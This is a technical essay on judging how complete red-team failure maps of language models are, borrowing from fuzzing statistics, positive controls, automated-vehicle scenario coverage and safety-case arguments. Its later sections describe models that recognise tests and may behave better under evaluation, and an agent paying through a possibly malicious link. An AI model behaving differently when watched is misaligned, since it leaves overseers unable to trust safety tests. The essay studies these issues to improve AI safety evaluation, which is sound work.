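To apply any of these methods to a failure map, a tester has to decide what counts as a new kind. Treating each cell as a kind gives the wrong answer. Once every cell contains at least two tests, no kind has turned up exactly once, so the estimated discovery probability is zero, even if the model fails constantly. The zero means only that there are no more cells to fill, and the first failure in a cell full of harmless answers wouldn't count as a discovery.

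Böhme avoided this by making the crash part of the definition. The equivalent on a failure map is to combine the cell with the judge's verdict, and perhaps with the type of harm. Here is how the choice could affect the estimate from a single set of 2,000 independent tests:

| What counts as a kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated discovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 0% |
| Cell and verdict | 6 | 0.3% |
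| Cell, verdict and type of harm | 50 | 2.5% |
| Exact wording of the prompt | 2,000 | 100% |

A finer definition of a kind of failure can raise the estimate but never lower it, because any kind seen only once will still have been seen only once after the tester divides the others. The definition has to be fine enough that any failure the developer cares about would count as new. If it is much finer than that, the tester will keep finding trivial differences forever.

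When a map shows no failures, every answer has the same verdict, so adding the verdict doesn't change the estimate. The estimate then depends entirely on how the tester classifies harmless answers. Relying on that classification makes sense if rare kinds of harmless answer indicate how much unusual behaviour remains unseen. Böhme hypothesises this for paths through a program, but it would need testing for language models.

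Lee and Böhme note that a single test can reveal several new things at once, which makes the Good–Turing formula overestimate the chance that the next test will find something new. In their example, the hundredth run of a program takes a rare route through about 1,000 blocks of code that no earlier run had reached. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. They correct this by counting the tests that contain something seen only once, instead of the things themselves, which gives 0.03. A tester whose judge scores ten types of harm per answer would need the same correction.

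Even with the right definition, the result is only an upper limit on the chance of finding a failure, and it may be far above the true chance. Lee and Böhme checked this limit on four programs with real bugs, using a blackbox fuzzer to rule out adaptive bias. The Good–Turing figure was about 120 to 3,600 times the true chance of finding a new bug, and the corrected figure was still about 40 to 350 times too high.

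An archive with one elite per cell doesn't contain the counts these formulas need, so the tester has to log every test with its cell and verdict.

### A stronger searcher

Each of these estimates applies only to the search method that produced it. The chance that another mutation finds something new may be tiny because the model has few failures left, or because these mutations are bad at finding them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient.

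Attackers can use a different search method from the developer's. On GPT-4.1 Nano, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on more than three times as many harmful requests as RainbowPlus did. A developer could have run RainbowPlus until it stopped finding new failures, correctly calculated a very low probability of discovering more with it, and still have been unprepared for an attacker using AutoDAN-Turbo.

### Trying the search on a known failure

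The most direct way to check whether a search can find a failure is to run it on a system known to have that failure. Scientists call this a positive control. If the search misses the failure there, finding nothing on another system is only weak evidence that the failure is absent.

Kaur shows how to turn this into a number. Let q₁ be the probability that a complete search finds harm in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it reports harm in an acceptably safe one. After n independent searches that all find nothing:

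evidence for safety, in bits = n × log₂((1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁))

Suppose a search finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It then finds nothing in 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely if the system is safe. That ratio is 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds that the system is safe. A tester using a fixed benchmark to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without harm to get as much evidence for the lower rate.

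The next table shows what clean results do to the beliefs of someone who starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

| Finds harm in unsafe systems (q₁) | Finds harm in safe systems (q₀) | Clean searches | Evidence | Remaining chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 6.34 bits | 1.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 1 | 0.36 bits | 44% |
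| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 50% |

A high success rate on unsafe systems isn't enough to make a clean run strong evidence of safety. If a search reports harm nearly as often in safe systems, perhaps because its judge raises false alarms, five clean runs provide less evidence than one clean run of a more discriminating search. All the rates in the table are hypothetical. The 30% row is an added example, and the other rates are Kaur's.

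The n in the formula is the number of searches, not prompts. In an adaptive search, each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones, so if the search starts in an unpromising direction, hundreds of later prompts may find nothing for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts during it. A second trial starts with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

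By this rule, the 15,000 queries behind the GPT-5-Mini map count as one trial. Counting them as 15,000 trials would multiply the evidence in bits by 15,000. Kaur considers this mistake the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula.

Mitra's study contains a rough positive control, Devstral-small-2, which had no dedicated safety training. All six strategies succeeded against it, so the prompts worked and the judge could recognise compliance. But we can't infer from a model that complies with everything whether the search would find a single weakness in a model that refuses almost everything. Llama-3-8B, with failures in 370 cells, has the same drawback as a control for GPT-5-Mini.

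A closer control would be a copy of the target model trained to fail on one narrow type of prompt. The testers would run their usual search on it, with the same budget and without knowing where the weakness was. Mutation testing does much the same for ordinary software. The result would apply only to weaknesses like the planted one. A search that reliably finds a weakness to ciphers may be unable to find one that appears only late in a conversation.

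The testers would also have to repeat the control several times. If the search finds the planted failure in nine runs out of ten, the best estimate of q₁ is 90%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 61%. With q₀ at 10%, a clean result on the real target would favour safety by a factor of nine if q₁ were 90%, but by only 2.3 if it were 61%.

The rate for safe systems, q₀, is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a system is safe. When no estimate is available, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, since this can only understate the evidence. Kaur also notes that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as positive controls for q₁ but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

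A control can also mislead if the target, unlike the control model, recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. The search would then have a high success rate on the control and find nothing in the target, even if the target fails with real users.

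## Failures outside the grid and scenario coverage for automated vehicles

A search can pass every control and still miss failures that its grid doesn't represent. The GPT-5-Mini map, for instance, has no cells for long conversations. If Munshi and colleagues had added a third axis that divided conversation length into ten intervals, the grid would have 6,250 cells, and the same tests of the same model would fill 452 of them, or 7% instead of 72%.

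A grid is complete if it has a place for everything that matters, regardless of how much of it the tests reached. Engineers who test automated vehicles have argued about this at length because they cannot test a car in every situation it will meet. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) defines a catalogue of driving scenarios as sufficiently complete if it adequately captures all the situations relevant to its intended use. The paper treats completeness as a yes-or-no property and coverage as a quantity, so testers can reach 100% coverage of an incomplete catalogue.

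### What a car has to handle

An automated car's operational design domain is the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as motorways in dry weather at up to 60 km/h. A narrow domain leaves less to test. But Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, write that they know of no method that defines a domain completely. So when a car fails, it may be unclear whether it was still inside its domain.

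Engineers describe what happens within the domain as scenarios, at several levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) introduced three:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | Another car cuts in ahead on a motorway |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | It cuts in 5 to 50 metres ahead, at 80 to 130 km/h |
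| Concrete | Exact values | It cuts in 12 metres ahead, at 105 km/h |

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) report in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that people have since used these terms inconsistently. They also define an abstract level that uses formal logic. On a failure map, the intervals that define a cell are like a logical scenario, and each prompt is like a concrete one. A logical scenario with continuous parameters contains infinitely many concrete ones, so no catalogue can list them all. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore ask only whether the list of types is complete.

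The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken. For example, glare might prevent a camera from detecting the vehicle ahead. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Engineers have identified the scenario, and the car handles it safely | Nobody has identified it, but the car would handle it safely |
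| **Hazardous** | Engineers have identified it, and the car does not handle it safely | Nobody has identified it, and the car would not handle it safely |

The aim is to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. Testing can turn an unknown hazard into a known one, and a successful repair then makes the scenario safe. On a failure map, the failing cells contain known hazards. Unknown hazards may lie in empty cells, in filled cells that look safe, or outside the grid, and coverage can't measure how many lie outside it.

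### Measuring scenario coverage

The simplest measure, from the review of certification methods by Zhao and colleagues, treats each test as representing a small region around it and calculates the share of regions in which the car passes. If a tester divides the cut-in example into steps of 5 metres and 5 km/h, there are 9 × 10 = 90 regions, and a car that passes a test in 81 of them has 90% coverage. In some of the other nine, the gap is too short for any car to avoid a collision, but the tester has to confirm this for each one. Zhao and colleagues also warn that distance driven can be misleading, since repeated trips along a quiet highway add very little coverage.

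**Classification trees.** Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, measure coverage over many types of scenario at once. They arrange features such as road type, weather and oncoming traffic in a tree, and a logical formula decides whether each feature is present in a recording. A scenario class is a permitted combination of features. The tree rules out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a road with one lane. Then:

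class coverage = scenario classes observed ÷ scenario classes the tree permits

A car at a junction may turn or go straight, with or without oncoming traffic, and with or without a pedestrian crossing, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. A single recording covers one of them, or 12.5%.

Schallau and colleagues applied this to simulated city traffic, which they cut into 113,767 short segments. The same segments gave very different figures depending on which part of the tree they counted:

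| Features counted | Class coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other vehicles and pedestrians | 72% |
| Roads and signs combined with vehicles and pedestrians | 48% |
| The full tree | 26% |

The tree follows the six-layer model, a published scheme for describing driving scenarios. The model's layers are the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to these two, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Schallau and colleagues left out temporary changes and digital information because their simulator had neither. Roadworks therefore had no branch on the tree, and even 100% coverage of the full tree would have provided no evidence about them.

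Many scenario catalogues are built from recordings of real drives. Such a catalogue can be incomplete because the recordings lack something that occurs in the domain, or because the catalogue lacks something that is in the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes separate measures for these two gaps.

To measure coverage of the domain, they give scenarios tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". They then check how often each tag occurs with each category of scenario, such as cutting in or overtaking. For a chosen target of n scenarios per pair:

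tag coverage = sum over all pairs of min(n, scenarios found for that pair) ÷ (n × number of pairs)

If the target is ten examples of each pair, and one of two pairs is found 50 times and the other 4 times, coverage is (10 + 4) ÷ 20 = 70%. The extra examples of the common pair don't make up for the missing examples of the rare one.

Three further formulas measure coverage of the recorded data:

- time coverage = moments that belong to at least one scenario ÷ all recorded moments
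- actor coverage = relevant road users that appear in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant road users
- actor-over-time coverage = the average, over relevant road users, of the share of their relevant time that they spend in a scenario

If a lorry drives beside the car for ten seconds but belongs to a scenario for only four of them, it counts fully towards actor coverage and contributes 40% to the last measure.

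De Gelder and colleagues tested the formulas on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They used 10 categories and 18 tags, and each of the 180 category-tag pairs occurred at least ten times, so tag coverage was 100% for a target of ten. But the tags described only the type, position, speed and movement of vehicles, not rain, darkness or roadworks.

Time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining moments, there was no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised coverage to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that using only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100% coverage but lose nearly all the important detail. Coverage can also rise if the software detects scenarios that did not happen.

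The two kinds of coverage can also work against each other. More categories help capture what is in the recordings, but some will be rare, which makes it harder to find every tag in combination with every category. De Gelder and colleagues add that even good coverage of the design domain may not be enough, because a car has to be safe in the conditions it actually meets.

### Has every type of scenario turned up?

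Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, estimate how much driving data is enough by treating scenario types like football stickers. A collector who buys random stickers wants to know how many it takes to complete the album. This is the coupon collector's problem. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all scenarios, the chance that S random recordings include it is:

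1 − (1 − pᵢ)^S

Multiplying these chances for all the types gives a good approximation of the chance of having seen them all. Hauer and colleagues used simulations instead.

An engineer doesn't know how many stickers are in the album, so they add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen frequency. They then calculate how many recordings would include every type, old and new, with 95% probability. If the engineer already has more recordings than that and nothing new has turned up, data collection can stop. For an invented motorway catalogue of 45 types, the results were:

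| Frequency of the undiscovered type | Recordings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 |

The undiscovered type is the rarest in each row, so it largely determines how many recordings are required. The first two figures follow the rule of three, and the third is about 11% higher than a direct calculation gives. A city catalogue with fifteen very rare types required 46,007 recordings when the undiscovered type had a frequency of 1 in 1,000, because the known types were harder to collect than the new one.

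Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to real motorway recordings. They had software group 9,841 of them into categories, and varied the number of categories. With an undiscovered type of frequency 1 in 1,000, the requirements were:

| Categories | Recordings needed | Are 9,841 enough? |
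|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

The same recordings pass or fail depending on how finely the software divides them, probably because some of the smaller categories contain only one recording. A type that occurs once in 9,841 recordings has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 29,500 recordings, which is close to the figure for 128 categories.

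That requirement is stricter than it needs to be, because the engineers have already seen the known types. If the recordings were a random sample of traffic, the chance that all 9,841 would miss a particular type that occurs in 1 in 1,000 recordings would be about 0.005%, however many categories the catalogue has. But the sample was not random, because Roßberg and colleagues had balanced it so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common.

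A more basic problem is that the stopping rule makes sense only if a recording can fail to fit the catalogue, and their software assigns every recording to the closest existing category. If a horse ran onto the motorway, the software would file the recording under some ordinary manoeuvre, and no new type would appear. Hauer and colleagues recognise the same limitation in an earlier set of city data, where researchers had sorted everything into six types they had chosen by hand.

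Hauer and colleagues also warn that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. The calculation covers only the kind of driving the recordings represent, and it assumes that the recordings are independent.

### Arguing that a catalogue is complete

Since data alone can't establish completeness, Glasmacher and colleagues combine it with an argument. They start from the claim that a catalogue is complete and split it into smaller claims, mostly along the six layers. For each claim, they state the opposite and look for evidence that would confirm or refute it:

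1. The claim might be that the catalogue defines all basic interactions between the car and another road user.
2. The opposite is that it omits at least one.
3. Engineers check whether the catalogue includes every meaningful combination of the properties that define such interactions.
4. They also try to assign real recordings to the catalogue. A recording that fits nowhere supports the opposite claim.

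Knowledge of the system can justify leaving things out of a catalogue. A radar can't detect colour, so a catalogue for a car that relies on radar doesn't need to include the colours of other vehicles. The same catalogue could be incomplete for a car with cameras, so completeness depends on the system as well as the road. In their example, Glasmacher and colleagues assume a system that responds only to the movements of other road users, and they exclude perception problems.

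They acknowledge that argument can reveal contradictions and plausible scenarios that nobody has recorded, but cannot reveal unforeseen scenarios. Those have to come from outside the argument, for instance from new recordings. A failure map has the same limit when its makers derive its axes from a list of hazards, since the list can contain only hazards that somebody thought of.

### Catalogues and the heavy tail

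Advocates of scenario catalogues argue that relying on test drives is worse, because the drives consist mostly of uneventful traffic and each change to the software can make old results less relevant. A catalogue lets engineers go straight to difficult situations in simulation, and lets a regulator see what they tried. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) describes a database built for this purpose and lists completeness of the catalogue and coverage of its data as separate measures of quality.

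*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against 95 types of conflict from a large study of human drivers. Using an existing list avoids the suspicion that developers chose one to suit their results, and this list is based on what happened on real roads. But it may omit mistakes that automated cars make and people rarely do.

Critics such as Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, argue that rare surprises have a heavy tail. Each surprise is extremely unlikely, but there are so many different ones that together they make up a large part of the risk. Finding and fixing them one at a time then reduces the risk very little.

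Suppose two cars each meet a surprise they can't handle once in 10,000 miles. Engineers drive each car for a million miles and perfectly fix every surprise they meet:

| | Few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different surprises | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in a billion miles |
| Surprises left after a million miles | Almost certainly none | About 99,900 |
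| Remaining frequency of any surprise | Almost zero | Once in 10,010 miles |

The engineers of the second car fix about a hundred problems, ten times as many as the others, but the car is hardly any safer.

Schallau and colleagues found a long tail of this shape in their simulated traffic. When they combined roads with moving objects, 15 of the 175 classes they observed accounted for 75% of the segments. But a rare class isn't necessarily dangerous, so this result doesn't show that hazards have a heavy tail.

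A catalogue doesn't need an entry for each surprise if the car responds to them in the same way. One entry for unexpected obstacles can cover mattresses, ladders and kangaroos if the car brakes for anything solid. But if its software misjudges the distance to an animal that hops, a successful test with a mattress doesn't show that the car can handle a kangaroo.

A catalogue also can't provide a permanent set of tests. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt show that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a test in which one version of a car changes lanes too close to another vehicle. A more cautious version might stay in its lane, so the same test wouldn't show how that version changes lanes.

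### What mileage can show

Mileage has one advantage over a catalogue because nobody has to list the surprises in advance. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated cars would therefore need about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single fatality would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

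Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has now driven almost as far. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported on a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. According to the analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

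This is strong evidence about the overall rate of injuries, and no catalogue could have provided it. It doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a company can measure their rate over a shorter distance.

An average can also hide a weakness in one part of the domain. Suppose a fleet does 95% of its driving on city streets, where it has 90% fewer injury crashes than people, and 5% on freeways, where it has 70% more. If human drivers crash equally often on both, the fleet's overall rate compared with theirs is:

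0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.70 = 0.18

That is 82% fewer crashes, the same as Waymo's overall figure, although this imaginary fleet is worse than human drivers on freeways.

Waymo's cars had problems on freeways that did not show up as injuries. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that the regulators saw an "imminent hazard" and cited repeated entries into active construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo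 told *Fortune* that nobody was hurt.

These incidents are a poor example of a surprise that nobody could have listed. The six-layer model, published years earlier, has a layer for temporary changes to the road, which covers construction closures. Having this type of hazard on a published list did not keep the cars out of construction zones. They entered repeatedly, so by November this was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448. A general heading for temporary changes doesn't mean that any test catalogue included this exact combination of a closure and patrol cars holding back traffic, or that Waymo had tested it.

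### Categories that AI safety tests leave out

Failure maps of language models have the same problem with completeness, and there are fewer ways to detect it. Neither Rainbow Teaming nor the method of Munshi and colleagues can identify a prompt that fits nowhere on its grid. Rainbow Teaming's categories are fixed, and its software picks a cell before writing each prompt, so it only targets prompts that belong in the grid. Munshi and colleagues give every prompt a score between 0 and 1 on both axes, so every prompt has a cell.

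Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what existing safety tests leave out. They studied agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a bank account. Their system, SafeAudit, works as follows:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, and turns them into 500 test cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
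2. Another step extracts safety rules from an existing benchmark, each one specific enough to prevent a failure that the benchmark contains.
3. The agent receives these rules as instructions and attempts the new cases.
4. A judge counts the cases in which the agent still acts unsafely.

uncovered rate = cases that remain unsafe under all the rules ÷ all new cases

In one case, a user asked an agent to reply to an invoice and pay through the link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. The agent's text could pass any check for harmful language because the harm lay in the choice of link. A grid that sorts prompts by topic and attack style has no axis for which link the agent chooses.

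Chen and colleagues summarise their finding as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour patterns uncovered, across three benchmarks and twelve environments. Individual results ranged from 5.6% to 78%. Averaged over the four environments in each benchmark, they were:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
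| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

None of the twelve individual results on AgentHarm reached 20%. Each rate is a share of the cases that SafeAudit generated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that a benchmark misses a fifth of all the ways an agent can fail.

The rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In the health environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to apply the rules to new situations. A high rate may therefore mean that the benchmark omitted something or that the agent followed the rules poorly. The judge was 91.5% accurate, so its errors could account for much of GPT-5's rates, which were only 6.6% to 13.4% across five environments.

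A separate check gives better evidence of gaps in the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues classified each remaining unsafe case by what went wrong, at which step and in what kind of situation, then compared it with the benchmark's cases. In most environments, more than half of these cases were new to the benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found every gap, since there is no limit to the possible unsafe interactions.

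Testers can also look directly for a missing axis by changing one factor while keeping the others fixed. Glasmacher and colleagues include this kind of sensitivity analysis as evidence. For the GPT-5-Mini map, a tester could take 100 stored prompts that drew harmless answers, spread each request over five messages, and run them again. If 20 drew harmful answers, the grid would need an axis for conversation length. If none did, the tester would have some reason to leave that axis out, at least for conversations of five messages.

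## Putting coverage evidence into a safety argument

A developer might argue in a safety case that a system is safe because the GPT-5-Mini map covers most of the grid and no cell contains a failure. Both statements about the map are accurate, but the conclusion depends on six more premises that the developer has left out.

| Conclusion | Missing premise | Reason to doubt it here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None of the stored answers was harmful. | The judge is sound. | Nobody checked the two judges against people. |
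| 2. No other prompt in the 452 filled cells draws a harmful answer. | Cells are uniform inside. | Each cell mixes ten types of harm and got about 33 prompts on average. |
| 3. No prompt in the 173 empty cells does either. | The search would have found any failures. | Nobody tried it on a model with one rare, known weakness. |
| 4. Nor does any prompt that the grid leaves out. | The axes are complete. | The grid has no place for long conversations. |
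| 5. The model gives its users no harmful answers. | It behaves in use as it does under test. | Many models can recognise a test. |
| 6. The product is safe to release. | The tested version is the deployed one. | The study used one dated version and short answers. |

A critic can defeat the argument by defeating any one of its six premises, so the developer has to support them all. A better map could provide evidence about the judge, the cells, the search and the axes, but not about how the model behaves with real users or which version they get.

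### Behaviour under test and in use

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave better during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell the two apart. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as chats and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

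Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

This measures what models can do when asked. It doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models still represent the difference between test prompts and real ones internally. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could tell the two apart from the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the classifier may have used differences in wording that don't affect the model's behaviour.

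Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide more direct evidence. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness of a test, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier findings that a model could often work out exactly what a safety test was for.

A model may behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that one decision, so combining many tests adds little.

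The problem may be smaller for attacks, because an attacker's prompt can look just like a tester's, and a model that refuses anything resembling a test would probably refuse the attacker too. Requests that look ordinary are the bigger concern. To test these, a developer can take real conversations, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues examined this technique and found that the result still carried traces of the model in the original conversation, even after they had replaced several messages.

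### The version that users get

Munshi and colleagues tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5-Mini and cut off its answers at 500 tokens (a few hundred words), so the judges could not see any harmful content that would have come later. A company that builds a product on the model may allow longer answers, add its own instructions or connect the model to other software. Any of these could change how the model fails.

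In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao proposes a way to tie test results to the exact system that produced them. Each result goes into a machine-readable record with the property tested, the measured value, the test conditions and a link to the logs. The record also contains a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Before a release, software compares these records with a written policy and blocks the release if they fall short. In one example, the policy requires a score above 0.95 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

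Checking the model's hash against the one recorded with the map would stop a developer from retraining a model and releasing it with an old map as evidence. Outside testers who reach a model only through the company's servers can't compute the hash, so they have to trust the version name. A matching hash also doesn't show that the test was good. If the policy required coverage above 70% and no failing cells, the GPT-5-Mini map would pass.

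### A gate that passed on checks it never ran

Automated release checks can also pass without running all their tests. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release check for a system that detects certain conditions in stored sensor data. It once reported a pass after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of its two false-alarm tests and only six of its eight consistency tests.

A database had not been set up, so every check that needed it produced an error. The software excluded those checks and passed the build because it found no violations among the rest. This continued for about two weeks.

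Jeon fixed the gate by comparing the number of completed checks with the number expected, and by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed on the same six out of eight checks that had been passing. The gate still did not test whether a check detected what it was supposed to, and separate work later found a detector that worked by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points.

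A clean map is open to the same mistake, because "no cell contains a failure" is also true of an empty grid. The 500-token limit could lead to this mistake. GPT-5-Mini can reason before it answers, and if that hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, some answers may have ended before any text appeared. A judge would probably call an empty answer safe. Counting the empty answers in the logs would show whether this happened.

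The map should therefore also have three results: 0 cells with a failure, 452 with no failure found, and 173 undetermined. Jeon also recommends testing any gate on an input for which every check fails to run. For a failure map, a tester could give the software only empty answers and see whether it reports a clean map.

### A narrower argument

The GPT-5-Mini map supports the claim that, in a search of 15,000 queries with these settings and these two judges, no stored answer in the 452 filled cells scored above 0.5. This claim doesn't extend to other prompts, so a developer needs further argument to make it useful.

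*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system. In the paper's example, the measured claim is that tests reached the required code coverage, and the useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code. The step from the measured claim to the useful one may depend on a condition, called a sideclaim. Here the sideclaim is that engineers measured coverage on the compiled program. This condition is needed because compiling can change the code.

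One useful claim the map can support is that the testers tried a wide range of indirect requests and claims of authority. This depends on the sideclaim that the prompts belong in their cells, which the developer could check by having a different model score their positions. The map also shows gaps in testing, and testers could start with any empty cells where other models are known to fail. In shorter searches of five other models, Munshi and colleagues found 28 cells where all five failed.

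Other claims in the safety case need their own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Testers tried a wide range of single prompts. | The map, with positions checked and tests counted in every cell |
| The search can find this kind of failure. | Repeated searches of models with planted weaknesses |
| Failures are rare in ordinary use. | A random sample of users' requests |
| The worst possible failure is tolerable. | Limits on what the product accepts or can do, or proof that it lacks a dangerous ability |
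| The grid leaves out nothing important. | A hazard analysis, and tests that vary other factors |
| Users get the version that the testers examined. | Matching hashes and settings |

If someone discredits the map, the developer loses the first claim but can still defend the failure rate with the random sample, whereas the original argument depended entirely on the map.

### Recording and answering a defeater

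Under *Assurance 2.0* (2020), developers keep defeaters in the safety case along with their responses, and use these records to assess confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby require them to answer every defeater or show that the doubt that remains poses a negligible risk. An entry for the GPT-5-Mini map might look like this:

- Claim: no answer in the search was harmful.
- Defeater: the judges may miss harmful instructions in dry technical language.
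- Test: two people who haven't seen the scores read all 452 stored answers, plus 500 chosen at random from the roughly 14,600 that the search discarded.
- Result: pending.

If the readers find three harmful answers about malware, the defeater stands, and the developer has to withdraw the claim, improve the judge and rescore the whole log. If they find no harmful answers, the defeater is only partly answered. At 95% confidence, up to 0.6% of the discarded answers, or almost 90, could still be harmful. The developer would either record that number as a remaining doubt and explain why it is acceptable, or have more of the discarded answers read.

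Outsiders can't run this test on the published map because Munshi and colleagues withheld the stored prompts to keep attackers from using them. That is a sensible precaution, but a developer who relies on such a map should give assessors private access to the prompts and answers.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that some of the people looking for defeaters come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It also suggests prioritizing defeaters by how much damage each would do to the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. By these criteria, counting the empty answers should come early, since it takes minutes and could invalidate the whole map.

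### Where safety-case frameworks put this evidence

Current frameworks treat adversarial testing as one part of a larger argument. In 2024, AISI expected safety cases to combine a red team's failure to break a system with experiments, mathematical and conceptual arguments, and evidence about the company and the setting. It also thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

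*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety case into separate arguments about ethics, the safety of the whole system, models built for a particular purpose, and general-purpose models. Evaluations, audits and red teaming support the argument about the general-purpose model. If a clinic used GPT-5-Mini to summarise medical records, the failure map would belong in that argument. The clinic would still need a system argument to deal with a summary that leaves out an allergy, since the map has no cell for that failure.

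Feakins and colleagues want the safety argument to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. They warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves decisions already made. Habli and colleagues note that the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the same danger. They also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

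A failure map made just before release can easily become paperwork that makes a system look safe without making it safer. Maps are better evidence if the developer made them throughout development and can show what changed in response to each one.

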